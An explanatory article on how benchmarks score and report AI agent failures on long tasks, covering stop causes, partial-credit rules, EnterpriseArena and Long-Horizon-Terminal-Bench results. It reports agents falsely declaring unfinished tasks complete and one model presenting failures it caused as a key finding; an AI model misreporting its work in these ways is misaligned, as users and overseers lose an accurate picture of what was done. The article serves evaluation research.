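# Reporting how AI agents fail on long tasks in benchmark evaluations

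## What does a benchmark record when an agent works through a long task?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as clicking links, running commands or editing files, and reading the result of each action before choosing the next. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the attempts. Developers use benchmarks to compare models and to check whether a change to an agent has helped. Most benchmarks reduce an agent's work to one figure, usually the share of tasks it completed, which doesn't show how the agent failed on the rest. Roig (2025) points out in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* that an accuracy of 75% does not show whether the failures in the other quarter are random or systematic, recoverable or catastrophic. At Google, Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, describe developers who see a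 composite score move by a few points and "have no idea why it changed".

Failure reporting also describes how far unsuccessful attempts got, what ended them and what went wrong. This becomes more necessary as tasks get longer. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) observe that a single pass/fail check becomes less informative as tasks require more steps. An agent that breaks down at its third action receives the same grade as one that gets only its two-hundredth wrong.

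### A run, from instruction to stop

The agent works in a loop. It receives an observation, such as the text of a web page or an error message, and chooses an action. Software carries out the action and returns a new observation. One turn of this loop is a step. A run, which many papers call an episode or a trial, is one complete attempt at one task, from the first instruction to the stop. The trajectory is the ordered record of every step in the run.

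A language model only produces text, so to act it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop to run in. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness as also determining what the model sees, how the agent recovers from failures and when execution may stop. A benchmark result therefore measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also points out. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, so two published scores for one model can differ because the harnesses differ.

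Often the agent ends the run itself. According to *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the loop in widely used coding harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex ends when the model delivers a result instead of requesting another action. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of tasks on replica websites, gave agents an explicit stop command. A run can also end because it exhausts its budget of steps, time, money or tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). Some simulations end at a terminal event, such as bankruptcy, that leaves the agent nothing more to do. Sometimes a technical error, such as a server crash or dropped connection, ends the run.

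Benchmarks differ a good deal in how long they let an agent run, and this affects what the trajectory contains. Roig capped runs at 20 rounds. Zhou and colleagues allowed 30 steps and also halted a run when the agent repeated one action more than three times on the same observation or produced three invalid actions in a row. Their rule cuts off a stall, in which the agent keeps acting without making progress. If the only limit were several hundred steps, a stall could fill the rest of the run.

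A time limit also requires a decision about whether to count time spent waiting. *Running Evals*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists limits on time, messages, tokens and cost in Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. An example in UK AISI's *Setting Limits* gives each run ten minutes of working time, with thirty minutes of total elapsed time as a backstop. UK AISI's *inspect ai.util* defines working time to exclude waiting, such as when a model provider limits the rate of requests. If waiting counted, an agent could run out of time because a provider was busy.

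### An order for headphones

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a certain pair of headphones, in black, from an online shop. The task requires eight actions: search for the headphones, open the product page, select black, add them to the basket, open the checkout, enter the address, enter the payment card, and confirm the order. The agent performs the first seven correctly. The shop then displays an order summary with a confirmation button at the bottom. The agent reports that the headphones are on their way and stops without ever pressing the button.

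An evaluator could record this run in at least four ways.

| Record | Entry for the headphones run | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome score | 0 | Whether the agent came close |
| Dense score, one point per correct action | 7 out of 8, or 0.875 | Which action is missing, and whether the task can succeed without it |
| Milestone record | Product found, basket filled, payment details entered; order not placed | Why the run went no further |
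| Failure label | Required final action omitted | How well the agent did everything else |

An outcome score depends only on whether the final state meets the goal. If a user wanted headphones and the agent didn't get them, zero is the right score. Anthropic defines the outcome the same way. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

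A dense score combines many measurements taken during the run. Here it shows that the agent can handle most of a purchase, which is useful to a developer. It would also give 0.875 to an agent that forgot to select black, completed the other seven actions and bought a white pair. That agent's user would have paid for the wrong headphones, while the first agent's user has no headphones but has lost nothing.

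Milestones are intermediate states that the benchmark defines, and a record of which ones the agent reached shows where its progress ended. If the record also includes the step at which the agent reached each milestone, it shows whether the agent progressed steadily or used most of its steps in one place, such as a search page.

A failure label names the kind of mistake an agent made, using the categories available. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business workflows, assigns each failed run exactly one label. One category covers agents that retrieve the necessary information but omit a required change, such as creating or refunding an order; it accounts for 2.9% of failures on average. Another, at 7.0%, covers agents that attempt the operations but leave the request unresolved, for example by missing a required confirmation. The headphones run fits the first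 category fairly well, except that the agent did change the basket, so a second labeller could reasonably choose the other category.

Real runs with the same score can differ just as much. On one task in *DetourBench* (2026), six runs failed and received the same binary score. Two stopped one action short of success, three ran out of budget after completing between 85% and 95% of the task, and one made a wrong commitment it could not undo.

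### What ended the run, what went wrong, and why

Reports on agent failures often mix three kinds of information. The stop cause is what ended the run. The failure mode is a recurring, describable way in which runs go wrong. The underlying cause is why the agent went wrong in that way. For the headphones run, the stop cause is the agent's own decision to stop, and the failure mode is omitting a required final action. The underlying cause is unknown, and each possible cause would need a different repair. The model may have mistaken the summary page for a receipt, the harness may have cut off the bottom of the page so that the button never reached the model, or training may have made the model less likely to spend money without asking.

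The stop cause can change while the failure mode stays the same. If a pop-up window had covered the button and the agent had kept clicking until the budget ran out, the order would still be unconfirmed. Similar failures occurred in *DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which tested five agents, with models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on tasks spread across phones, desktop computers and smart-home devices. Each run was limited to 50 steps. Among the runs that exhausted the budget, 34.9% failed at an operation on the target device, and the examples include agents that had filled in a web form but could not confirm its submission.

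Li and colleagues report the three kinds of information separately. They first count how failed runs ended. The agent exhausted its budget in 41.7% of them and wrongly declared the task complete in the other 58.3%. They then assign each run a failure type based on the earliest major deviation that dominated what followed, and finally read representative trajectories to identify likely mechanisms. Confidence should fall at each stage, because counting stop causes is close to mechanical, assigning failure types requires judgement, and the mechanisms rest on selected examples.

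*Reveree* (2026), a study of agents that reverse-engineer software, conflates stop causes with failure modes. Under the heading "Failure Modes," it reports that of 852 failed runs, 50% exhausted the budget, 25% gave up, 19% hit a cap on planning rounds, 4% met tool errors, and the system killed or timed out the remaining 2%. These stop causes alone don't show how many runs failed because the budget was too small. Raising the budget from $3 to $5 per challenge turned only 14% of Claude Opus's failures under its basic strategy into successes, though $5 may still have been too little for some of the others.

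Agents can also behave in opposite ways and still have the same stop cause. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), agents had at most 24 steps to answer each question with the help of a scientific simulator. In more than 60% of the failures of Claude Opus and Sonnet, the agent reached that limit after it had already committed to an answer. An agent running Gemini Flash 3 reached it on 117 of 200 questions without giving any final answer. The budget also matters more in some benchmarks than in others. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), where coding agents repeatedly extend their own programs, only 12% of failed stages ran to within five minutes of the time limit.

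An evaluator usually has to change something and run the agent again to establish the underlying cause of a failure. Zhou and colleagues did so in 2023, after trajectories showed that GPT-4 had stopped early on 54.9% of feasible tasks, wrongly declaring them impossible. They suspected one sentence in the instructions, which told the agent how to answer if it believed a task could not be done. Removing the sentence raised GPT-4's overall success rate from 11.70% to 14.41%, which tied part of the problem to the prompt, but its recognition of impossible tasks fell from 77.78% to 44.44%.

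### What makes a task long

"Long" can refer to the number of steps, the elapsed time or the time a human would need, and these measures can differ widely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions and 22 minutes in which only two actions changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. The paper contrasts Vending-Bench, a business simulation whose runs exceed 20 million tokens although each decision is simple, with RE-Bench, which sets time budgets of up to eight hours.

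Even by step count, the label covers a wide range. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) applies it to runs that average 28 steps on software repairs and 10 on biological data analysis, with some runs reaching 200. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which tested 17 models on command-line tasks, the average run took 239 steps, 88.9 minutes and 9.8 million tokens. (That benchmark calls a single step an "episode", the word most other papers use for a whole run.)

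*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by estimating how long it takes a human expert. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to the human's working time, not the agent's. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. METR also requires the parts of a task to be connected, so it counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. As of May 2026, METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

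The length of a run also depends on how well the agent performs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run realizes, since repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. For the same reason, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) does not count a simple task as long just because an agent spent 50 actions failing at it. If the headphones agent reopened the product page thirty times before adding the product to the basket, the trajectory would grow, but the purchase would still need eight actions.

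*DeLoop* (2026), which trains agents to stop repeating themselves, shows that most of a trajectory can be unnecessary. On 164 of its 300 test tasks, the trained agent answered within four steps on average. On those tasks, it solved 30.1% of runs and averaged 2.7 steps, while the comparison agent solved the same share but averaged 13.0. The gap probably overstates the typical saving because it covers only tasks on which the trained agent was quick.

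Longer runs are commonly observed to fail more often, but task difficulty can explain this, because hard tasks produce both long runs and failures. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites Mehtiyev and Assunção's analysis of 9,374 trajectories, in which longer runs failed less often once they controlled for difficulty. In *Multi-step SWE*, passing and failing attempts by the same model at the same stage were about equally long.

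### From outcomes to progress

Outcome-only grading began as an improvement on several earlier benchmarks that compared an agent's actions with a reference sequence, which penalised agents for finding another valid route. For WebArena, Zhou and colleagues wrote programs that inspect the result, for example by checking that an order the user asked for exists. Their best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the 812 tasks, against 78.24% for humans on a sample. In the same year, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected 2,294 problems from public software projects. The benchmark measures the percentage of problems resolved, and a solution counts only if the proposed change applies cleanly and all the associated tests pass. The original experiments did not use an agent loop; each model received selected files and wrote one change. The best, Claude 2, resolved 1.96%. According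 to Anthropic, models later went from 40% to more than 80% in a single year on SWE-bench Verified, a version with more reliable test problems. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists successors with longer tasks, such as SWE-bench Pro. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes a similar revision of WebArena, called WebArena-Verified, which has audited tasks and deterministic checks.

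A success rate separates agents poorly when nearly every run fails. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced a progress rate, which measures how close a run has come to the goal. The task of putting a clean egg in a microwave, for example, has four subgoals (open the fridge, take out an egg, clean it and put it in the microwave), and each adds a quarter to the progress rate. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b had success rates of 2.1% and 3.9%, but progress rates of 18.9% and 24.6%. The progress rate correlated with human ratings of the same trajectories at above 0.95 on every task where Ma and colleagues compared the two.

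AgentBoard also contained a case similar to the headphones run. CodeLlama-34b often failed to issue the "finish" command in tool-using tasks, and it ended with more progress but fewer successes than the smaller CodeLlama-13b. Ma and colleagues treated this as a reason to prefer the progress rate, because a single habit affects it less. For a user who needs the task finished, that habit may be the most important fact about the agent. The progress rate also records the highest progress reached in a run, so an agent that filled a basket and later emptied it would not score lower for emptying it. Human annotators supplied AgentBoard's subgoals, which made new tasks laborious to add. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) keeps the idea of a progress rate but has a language model judge each subgoal against a written note, which reduces the need for custom grading software.

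## How can a high average score conceal a failed run?

AgentBoard's progress rate is one way to reduce a long trajectory to a single number. Other benchmarks use different methods, and which of two agents looks better can depend on the method.

Suppose two agents each run a simulated company for up to 132 months. In run A, the company survives to the end and scores 10 points every month. In run B, the company scores 15 points a month and goes bankrupt after month 60. The table gives both runs' scores under six rules. N is the number of steps the task allows (here, 132), and n is the number that passed before the run ended. The score at each step is r, and p is the progress made by that step (here, the monthly score). For subtask credit, each subtask has a weight w, and c is 1 if the agent completed it and 0 if not. The four equal subtasks in this example are reaching the end of months 33,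 66, 99 and 132.

| Rule | Formula | Run A | Run B | What the score conceals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | 1 if the final state meets the goal, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | How far a failed run got |
| Mean over the full horizon | (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / N | 10 | 6.8 | Whether the agent did poorly throughout or well until a collapse |
| Mean up to termination | (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n | 10 | 15 | That the run ended early |
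| Best progress reached | the largest of p₁, p₂, … pₙ | 10 | 15 | Whatever the agent lost after its peak |
| Weighted subtask credit | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ, with weights adding up to 1 | 1 | 0.25 | Which subtask is missing, and whether the others are worth anything without it |
| Score under a hard condition | the mean up to termination if the company survived, otherwise 0 | 10 | 0 | How close a failed run came to meeting the condition |

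The bankrupt company has the higher mean up to termination, 15 to 10, because the 72 months it missed do not count. Run B would still average 15 if the company had gone bankrupt after month 6. The rule can even penalise survival. Suppose a third agent matches run B for 60 months and then keeps the company alive through a long recession at 5 points a month. Its average is only 9.5, lower than run B's, even though it avoided bankruptcy.

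Counting the missing months as zeros lowers run B's average to 900 points over 132 months, or about 6.8 a month, which puts the surviving company first. But run B would still have won if it had scored more than 22 points a month before its collapse. Whether that ranking would be a mistake depends on what the points measure. If they are profits that an owner withdraws each month, five very good years may be worth more than eleven mediocre ones. If they are the value of the company, bankruptcy reduces them to zero.

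Weighted subtask credit depends on a similar judgement. The headphones agent, which did everything except confirm the order, scores 0.875 if all eight actions have equal weight and 0.5 if the confirmation carries half the weight. It scores zero only if the other seven actions carry no weight, which makes the rule an outcome score.

### One simulator, two scoring rules

The same choice arose in EnterpriseArena, a benchmark introduced in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026). An agent manages the finances of a simulated consumer lending company for 132 months, starting with $15 million in cash and 5,000 borrowers. Each month, it can make up to 20 requests for information and take one action: close the books to get accurate accounts, ask for outside funding, or pass. Funding arrives one to six months after a successful funding request, so an agent that waits until cash is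 nearly gone may get it too late.

If the cash balance falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero. A company that survives receives a valuation at the end:

score = 5 × revenue over the last twelve months + cash − $5,000 × number of information requests

EnterpriseArena applies a hard condition to the final outcome. Han and colleagues report that only 16% of runs by eleven models survived all 132 months. However, the survival rates they list for the individual models average about 19%, and the average is 16% only if Gemini 3.1 Pro is excluded. That model's listed rate is 50%, which is impossible with the five runs stated for each model, so it probably had a different number of runs.

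The results also include a row of averages, which gives 26% survival and a score of $28.2 million. That row includes the human baseline, two finance professionals who both survived and averaged $152.2 million. The eleven models alone average about $16.9 million, so reading the row as a summary of the models overstates their score by two thirds.

A model's average can mislead even when bankruptcies are scored as zero. The average then equals the survival rate multiplied by the average valuation of the surviving companies. GLM-5 averaged $29.2 million with a survival rate of 20%. Over five runs, that means four bankruptcies and one company worth about $146 million, close to the human average. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged less, $26.1 million, although half of its companies survived. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, survived in 80% of runs, and its surviving companies were worth about $98.5 million each.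 It led because it avoided bankruptcy more often, even though its surviving companies were worth less on average than GLM-5's one survivor. With so few runs, one more or one fewer bankruptcy could change the ranking of several of these models.

Agents that score zero can also fail in different ways. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each went bankrupt in every run, after 43 months on average. GPT-5.4 took no action in 99.1% of months. DeepSeek-V3.1 made almost five information requests a month and closed the books in 14.6% of months, but it raised little money. A developer would probably try different fixes for an agent that does almost nothing and one that investigates but doesn't raise the money it needs.

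A best-progress score would have made these failures look like successes. On average, cash peaked at $38.9 million for GPT-5.4 and $38.8 million for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, both more than twice the starting balance, although the Llama model never raised outside funding. The simulated company accumulates cash in its early months with very little help from the agent, and a best-progress score based on cash would credit the agent for it.

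Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Graphs*, later used the simulator to test a method that advises an agent at each step, using a graph of procedures and their order. They kept the valuation formula but applied it every month, averaged the monthly values up to termination, and then averaged across runs. The formula still gives a bankrupt company a monthly score of zero, but the averaging stops when the run ends, so that zero can affect one month at most. Lu and colleagues point out that a run ending in bankruptcy can therefore have a positive score, and they report survival rates and average lifespans beside it. Each row below covers 50 test runs.

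| Model | Graph | Survived 132 months | Average lifespan in months | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 44% | 89.8 | $78.9 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 58% | 98.6 | $70.4 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 6% | 50.3 | $31.9 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 34% | 79.2 | $37.2 million |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | No | 26% | 63.8 | $39.4 million |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Yes | 40% | 75.1 | $39.6 million |
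| Gemini 3.5 Flash | No | 0% | 33.6 | $28.6 million |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Yes | 0% | 40.6 | $29.1 million |

Score and survival support opposite conclusions about whether the graph helped Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the graph, its score was more than $8 million lower, but 29 companies survived instead of 22. Chance could account for that difference of seven runs. Lu and colleagues also tested two methods that give the agent a memory of earlier runs. Of the four configurations, Claude without any of these aids had the lowest survival rate and the highest score.

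The valuation formula may explain part of this. It adds the company's cash but does not subtract its debts, so money the agent borrows raises the monthly score as soon as it arrives. Claude raised an average of $152 million per run without the graph and $130 million with it. The configuration with the lowest score, one of the memory methods, raised $97 million. This pattern is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it, because an agent that raises more money may also manage the company differently.

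Gemini 3.5 Flash is the closest real counterpart to run B. Without the graph, it raised no money, and every company went bankrupt before month 59. Its score is nevertheless about nine tenths of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Under the original rule, all 50 runs would score zero. If the average covered the full 132 months, with zeros after bankruptcy, the score would be roughly $7 million instead of $28.6 million. (This is an estimate from the average lifespan, which is reasonable here because the runs ended at similar times.)

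The two papers' scores also measure different things, although both come from the same simulator and are in millions of dollars. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored $26.1 million in the first paper, with half its companies surviving, and $31.9 million without the graph in the second, with 6% surviving. The higher score is not evidence that the agent improved. The survival rates may differ because of the harness or the small number of runs in the first paper.

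### Ninety-nine correct steps in a hundred

Average accuracy per step can also be high while most runs fail. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, a task takes 100 steps, and any wrong step ruins the run. The agent's chance of completing the task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so it fails in nearly two runs out of three. Over 239 steps, the average length of a run in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, it would succeed about 9% of the time. To complete 90% of the 100-step tasks, it would need to get 99.9% of steps right.

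The 37% completion rate assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. If they aren't, the same accuracy per step can produce very different completion rates. Suppose an agent misreads the instructions in one run out of a hundred, gets every step of that run wrong, and makes no mistakes in the other 99. Its accuracy per step is 99%, and it completes 99% of its tasks. An agent that makes exactly one mistake in every run has the same accuracy per step but never completes a task.

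The calculation also assumes that the agent never recovers. If it repaired nine out of ten mistakes before they did any damage, only one step in a thousand would go permanently wrong, and it would complete about 90% of the tasks. A real agent usually reads its own earlier actions before choosing the next one. An earlier mistake can therefore mislead it again or give it evidence that helps it recover, so the assumption that steps fail independently is doubtful. An evaluator can check that assumption only by labelling the individual steps of many runs.

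The average can also conceal failure because, in many tasks, most steps are easy and only a few are hard. Opening a product page and confirming a payment each count as one step, so an agent that always opens pages correctly but is unreliable at confirming payments can still have a very high average. Adding more easy steps would raise the average without making the agent any more likely to complete the purchase.

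### Averages across tasks

Benchmarks also average over tasks, and some indices combine many benchmarks into a single score. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A developer choosing a coding model by the overall index would have picked the one with the weaker coding results.

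In October 2026, Epoch also tested six models on 11 tasks that its own staff do, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The score is the share of requirements met on the rubric Epoch would use to judge a human employee's work, so it is a form of subtask credit. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% each.

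Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that "A 65% score is still a failed task". Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements, in which case 65% would overstate how close they were to doing the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. Such an output can meet many requirements, such as a clear question and a tidy analysis, and still reach a conclusion that nobody should use.

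The choice of tasks affects the average too. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once a model can do them keeps the test difficult, but the average for the remaining tasks then understates how much of the work AI can do. Averages from before and after a removal also cover different tasks, so comparing them directly would be misleading. With so few tasks, each one has a large effect on the average. If 11 tasks have equal weight, a single task on which one model scores 100% and another 0% shifts the difference between their averages by nine points.

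In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on Epoch's work. None of the six, including the two that led Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model can therefore lead an index and still produce work that a person has to check and correct.

The differences in average score among the six models didn't matter to someone deciding whether to hand over a task without checking the result. They could matter a lot to someone planning to correct the output by hand, since a better draft might take less time to fix.

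### Why evaluators still use dense scores

The main argument for dense scores, which also underlies AgentBoard's progress rate, is that they can separate models that nearly always fail. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) make this argument in detail in *AI4AI-Bench*. Their benchmark gives an agent four hours to improve the training algorithm in a research project. The evaluators then run the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and measure the resulting model. They point out that recording only whether the new algorithm beat the original would not distinguish a marginal improvement from a large one, or a narrow failure from a complete one.

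They instead place each result between three reference points: u, the result of a model that has learned nothing about the task; b, the result of the original algorithm; and o, the best possible result. A submission with result x receives

- 0.1 × (x − u) / (b − u) if it does no better than the original algorithm
- 0.1 + 0.9 × (x − b) / (o − b) if it does better

The ten tasks use different measurements, so a common scale makes it possible to average their results. A submission that produces no model gets 0, one that matches the original gets 0.1, and one that reaches the best possible result gets 1.

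The score depends on the scale used to measure progress. One task measures perplexity, which describes how badly a language model predicts text, with 1 as a perfect result. Lowering perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2 covers 71% of the distance to perfection on a linear scale, but only 30% on a logarithmic scale. Chi and colleagues use the logarithmic scale because it matches how their other prediction tasks measure error. The same submission would score about 0.74 on the linear scale and 0.37 on the logarithmic one.

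Chi and colleagues tested six systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in 29 configurations in August 2026. The 290 submissions averaged 0.166, above the 0.1 a submission scores for leaving the algorithm unchanged. Yet 124 of them, or 43%, scored below 0.1, meaning they left the project worse off than before. The average can still be above 0.1 because a submission can lose at most 0.1 compared with the original but can gain up to 0.9. For example, nine submissions that produced no model and one perfect submission would average 0.1, the same as ten that changed nothing.

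The other argument for dense scores concerns training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the behaviour that earned higher rewards more likely. When nearly every attempt fails and the reward only records success, most attempts receive the same zero, which provides no basis for favouring one failed attempt over another. A dense score can give a higher reward to an attempt that came closer to success, which is why Chi and colleagues consider it better suited to training as well as to comparison.

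Training an agent on a flawed score can also teach it the wrong behavior. In the invented example, an agent trained on the mean up to termination would receive a reward of 15 for letting the company go bankrupt after month 60, but only 9.5 for getting it through the recession.

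## Did the agent finish the task, and did it know whether it had?

Partial credit shows how far an agent got, but not why it stopped there or whether it treated the task as complete. A user can take over when an agent reports that it has failed, but may not discover the problem until later if the agent reports success on an unfinished task.

### Fifty passes in 782 runs

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* has 46 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. In many, the agent has to repair a deliberately broken program, such as one that checks measurements in CT scans. In others, it reproduces a published experiment, advises on the purchase of a company or plays chess against a program stronger than any human. Each of 17 models attempted every task once, for a total of 782 runs of up to 90 minutes each. The models include Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but not GPT-6 Astra or any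 version of Claude. The results date from October 2026.

When a run ends, a grading program inspects the files and outputs the agent left. The score is a form of weighted subtask credit, with each subtask scored from 0 to 1. For example, if the agent must reproduce a measurement, a result close enough to the original gets full credit, and less accurate results get less. Although the benchmark describes its grading as dense, the program checks only the final state. An agent that repaired a program after half an hour and later broke it again would get no credit for the repair, whereas AgentBoard's progress rate would still count it.

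A run passes if it scores at least 0.95.

| Score | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or above | 50 | 6.4% |
| 0.75 to 0.95 | 90 | 11.5% |
| 0.05 to 0.75 | 401 | 51.3% |
| Below 0.05 | 241 | 30.8% |

Pass/fail grading would count every run in the last three groups as a failure, although 90 came close to passing and 241 achieved almost nothing. Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks, but five of its runs were near-misses, and one of them scored 0.94. Its mean score of 0.25 doesn't show these near-misses either, though they supply more than a third of its total score. It averaged only about 0.17 on the other 41 tasks.

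The passing threshold is partly arbitrary. About half of the 50 passing runs scored below a perfect 1.0, and ten of the 17 models had no perfect run. With a threshold of 0.9, Kimi K2.6 would have passed at least one task.

The models' rankings by pass rate and by mean score agree only moderately, with a Spearman correlation of 0.74 (1 means identical rankings, 0 means unrelated ones). Some agreement is inevitable, because every pass adds at least 0.95 to a model's total. Many models also tie on pass rate, with five passing two tasks each and four passing one. The mean score separates the tied models, but with only one run per task, a difference such as 0.27 for GPT-5.4 against 0.32 for GLM 5.2 could easily be chance. Repeating every run would help, but it would cost roughly $8,400, at an average of $10.79 per run.

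Partial credit also helps explain why one model leads another. Grok 4.5 came first, with 13 passes and a mean score of 0.51, while GLM 5.2 had one pass and a mean of 0.32. On the tasks each model failed, their averages were about 0.32 and 0.30, so Grok 4.5's lead came almost entirely from the tasks it passed. This comparison probably understates Grok 4.5's ability somewhat, because the 33 tasks it failed are likely to be harder on average than the 45 that GLM 5.2 failed.

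A score means different things on different tasks. In the chess task, credit depends on how long the agent survives before checkmate, so a high score doesn't mean that it nearly won. In a repair task, a score of 0.9 may mean that only one bug keeps the program from working.

### What a 90-minute limit measures

Most of the runs that didn't pass in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* ran out of time. Of 660 such runs, 518 (79%) ended with the agent still working at the 90-minute limit. In another 124 (19%), the agent stopped by itself, and technical errors ended the remaining 3%.

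These counts do not fit 17 models. If 50 of 782 runs passed, 732 would be unresolved, not 660. The July 2026 version of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* tested 15 models and had a mean pass rate of 4.3%, or 30 passes in 690 runs, which leaves exactly 660 unresolved. The stop causes therefore almost certainly come from that earlier version. Its best model passed 15.2% of tasks, so the counts cannot include Grok 4.5, which passed 28.3%.

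The missing runs would not change the main finding. If the counts for the first 15 models still hold, 72 unresolved runs are missing. Timeouts would account for 71% of all unresolved runs if none of the 72 timed out, and 81% if all of them did.

An agent that runs out of time may be unable to do the task or may only be too slow. Some models can take many more steps than others within a time limit. GPT-5.4 averaged 302 steps in 79 minutes (about 16 seconds per step), while GLM 5.1 averaged 120 in 93 minutes (about 46 seconds per step). That time includes the model's computation, the commands it runs and any wait for the company that hosts the model, so part of the difference may not come from the agent's decisions. However, the extra steps didn't help GPT-5.4 much. It passed one task, and GLM 5.1 passed two.

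Many of the runs that timed out probably needed far more than a few extra minutes, judging by their scores, which averaged between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. At a steady rate, an agent that scored 0.35 after 90 minutes would need more than four hours in total to finish, and one that scored 0.10 would need 15 hours. Progress is rarely steady, so these are only rough estimates.

Few of the near-misses, by contrast, can have ended by the agent's own choice, since only 14 of the runs that agents ended themselves scored 0.75 or above. Most of the others had probably run out of time. Some might have passed with another 20 minutes, or the agents might have been stuck on the last problem. Evaluators could find out whether more time would help by letting such runs continue and recording the score after, say, 90, 180 and 360 minutes. If the scores kept rising, the benchmark was mainly measuring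 speed under the original limit.

The limit also influenced the choice of tasks. The benchmark's developers repeatedly ran DeepSeek V4 Pro for 90 minutes and adjusted the tasks until they were difficult but still solvable in principle. This may put DeepSeek V4 Pro at a disadvantage compared with models that weren't used to adjust the tasks, because the adjustments targeted what it could already do.

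Hy3 averaged 176 minutes per task, almost twice the 90-minute limit. A few other models averaged slightly over 90 minutes, which shutting down and grading could explain, but those steps are unlikely to account for Hy3's extra 86 minutes. Hy3 passed only one task, so any extra time did not raise its ranking much. Leaving it out lowers the average duration across models from 88.9 minutes to 83.4.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* acknowledges that its rankings partly reflect how efficiently agents use time. That is reasonable to measure for a user with a deadline, but someone who can leave an agent working overnight would learn more from a test with a longer time limit.

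### Stopping with time to spare

In the 124 runs that agents ended themselves, they still had time to work. Their average score when they stopped ranged from 0.11 for Kimi K2.6 to 0.51 for Kimi K2.7 Code. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* interprets this as a difference in how well models judge when a task is complete, but the scores alone cannot establish that. An agent that stops at 0.11 may have mistaken a small repair for the whole job, or it may have recognised that it could not do the job and said so. An evaluator would have to read the agent's final message to tell these cases apart.

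The benchmark counts a run as a false finish only if the agent stopped by itself with a score between 0.75 and 0.95. There were 14 such runs. In one, Kimi K2.7 Code stopped at 0.92 on a task to make a database faster. The count would exclude an agent that did a third of the work and announced that everything was finished, even though that is also a false finish in the ordinary sense. DevicesWorld counted false declarations of completion at any level of progress.

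Half of the 14 false finishes occurred on one task, in which the agent acts as a lawyer on four cases. It works through 70 stages and about 600 documents, submitting answers along the way. Seven models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. If submitted answers are final, an agent that has completed all 70 stages has no reason to continue, and its score reflects wrong answers, not a poor decision about when to stop. If it can still revise them, it missed a chance to correct them in the remaining time. Either way, seven results on one task are weaker evidence of a general tendency than seven results on different tasks would be.

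The agents also had limited information about how well they were doing. On the repair tasks, they could run a few simple checks, but most of the score came from hidden tests with harder inputs, such as missing values or rotated images. An agent could therefore pass every check it was able to run and still have serious faults in its program. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* argues that agents should look for such faults themselves before they stop. A careful programmer would do the same, for example by writing more tests. But a false finish on these tasks shows that the agent checked too little, which is a milder failing than ignoring a visible error.

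### Grading the result and the report separately

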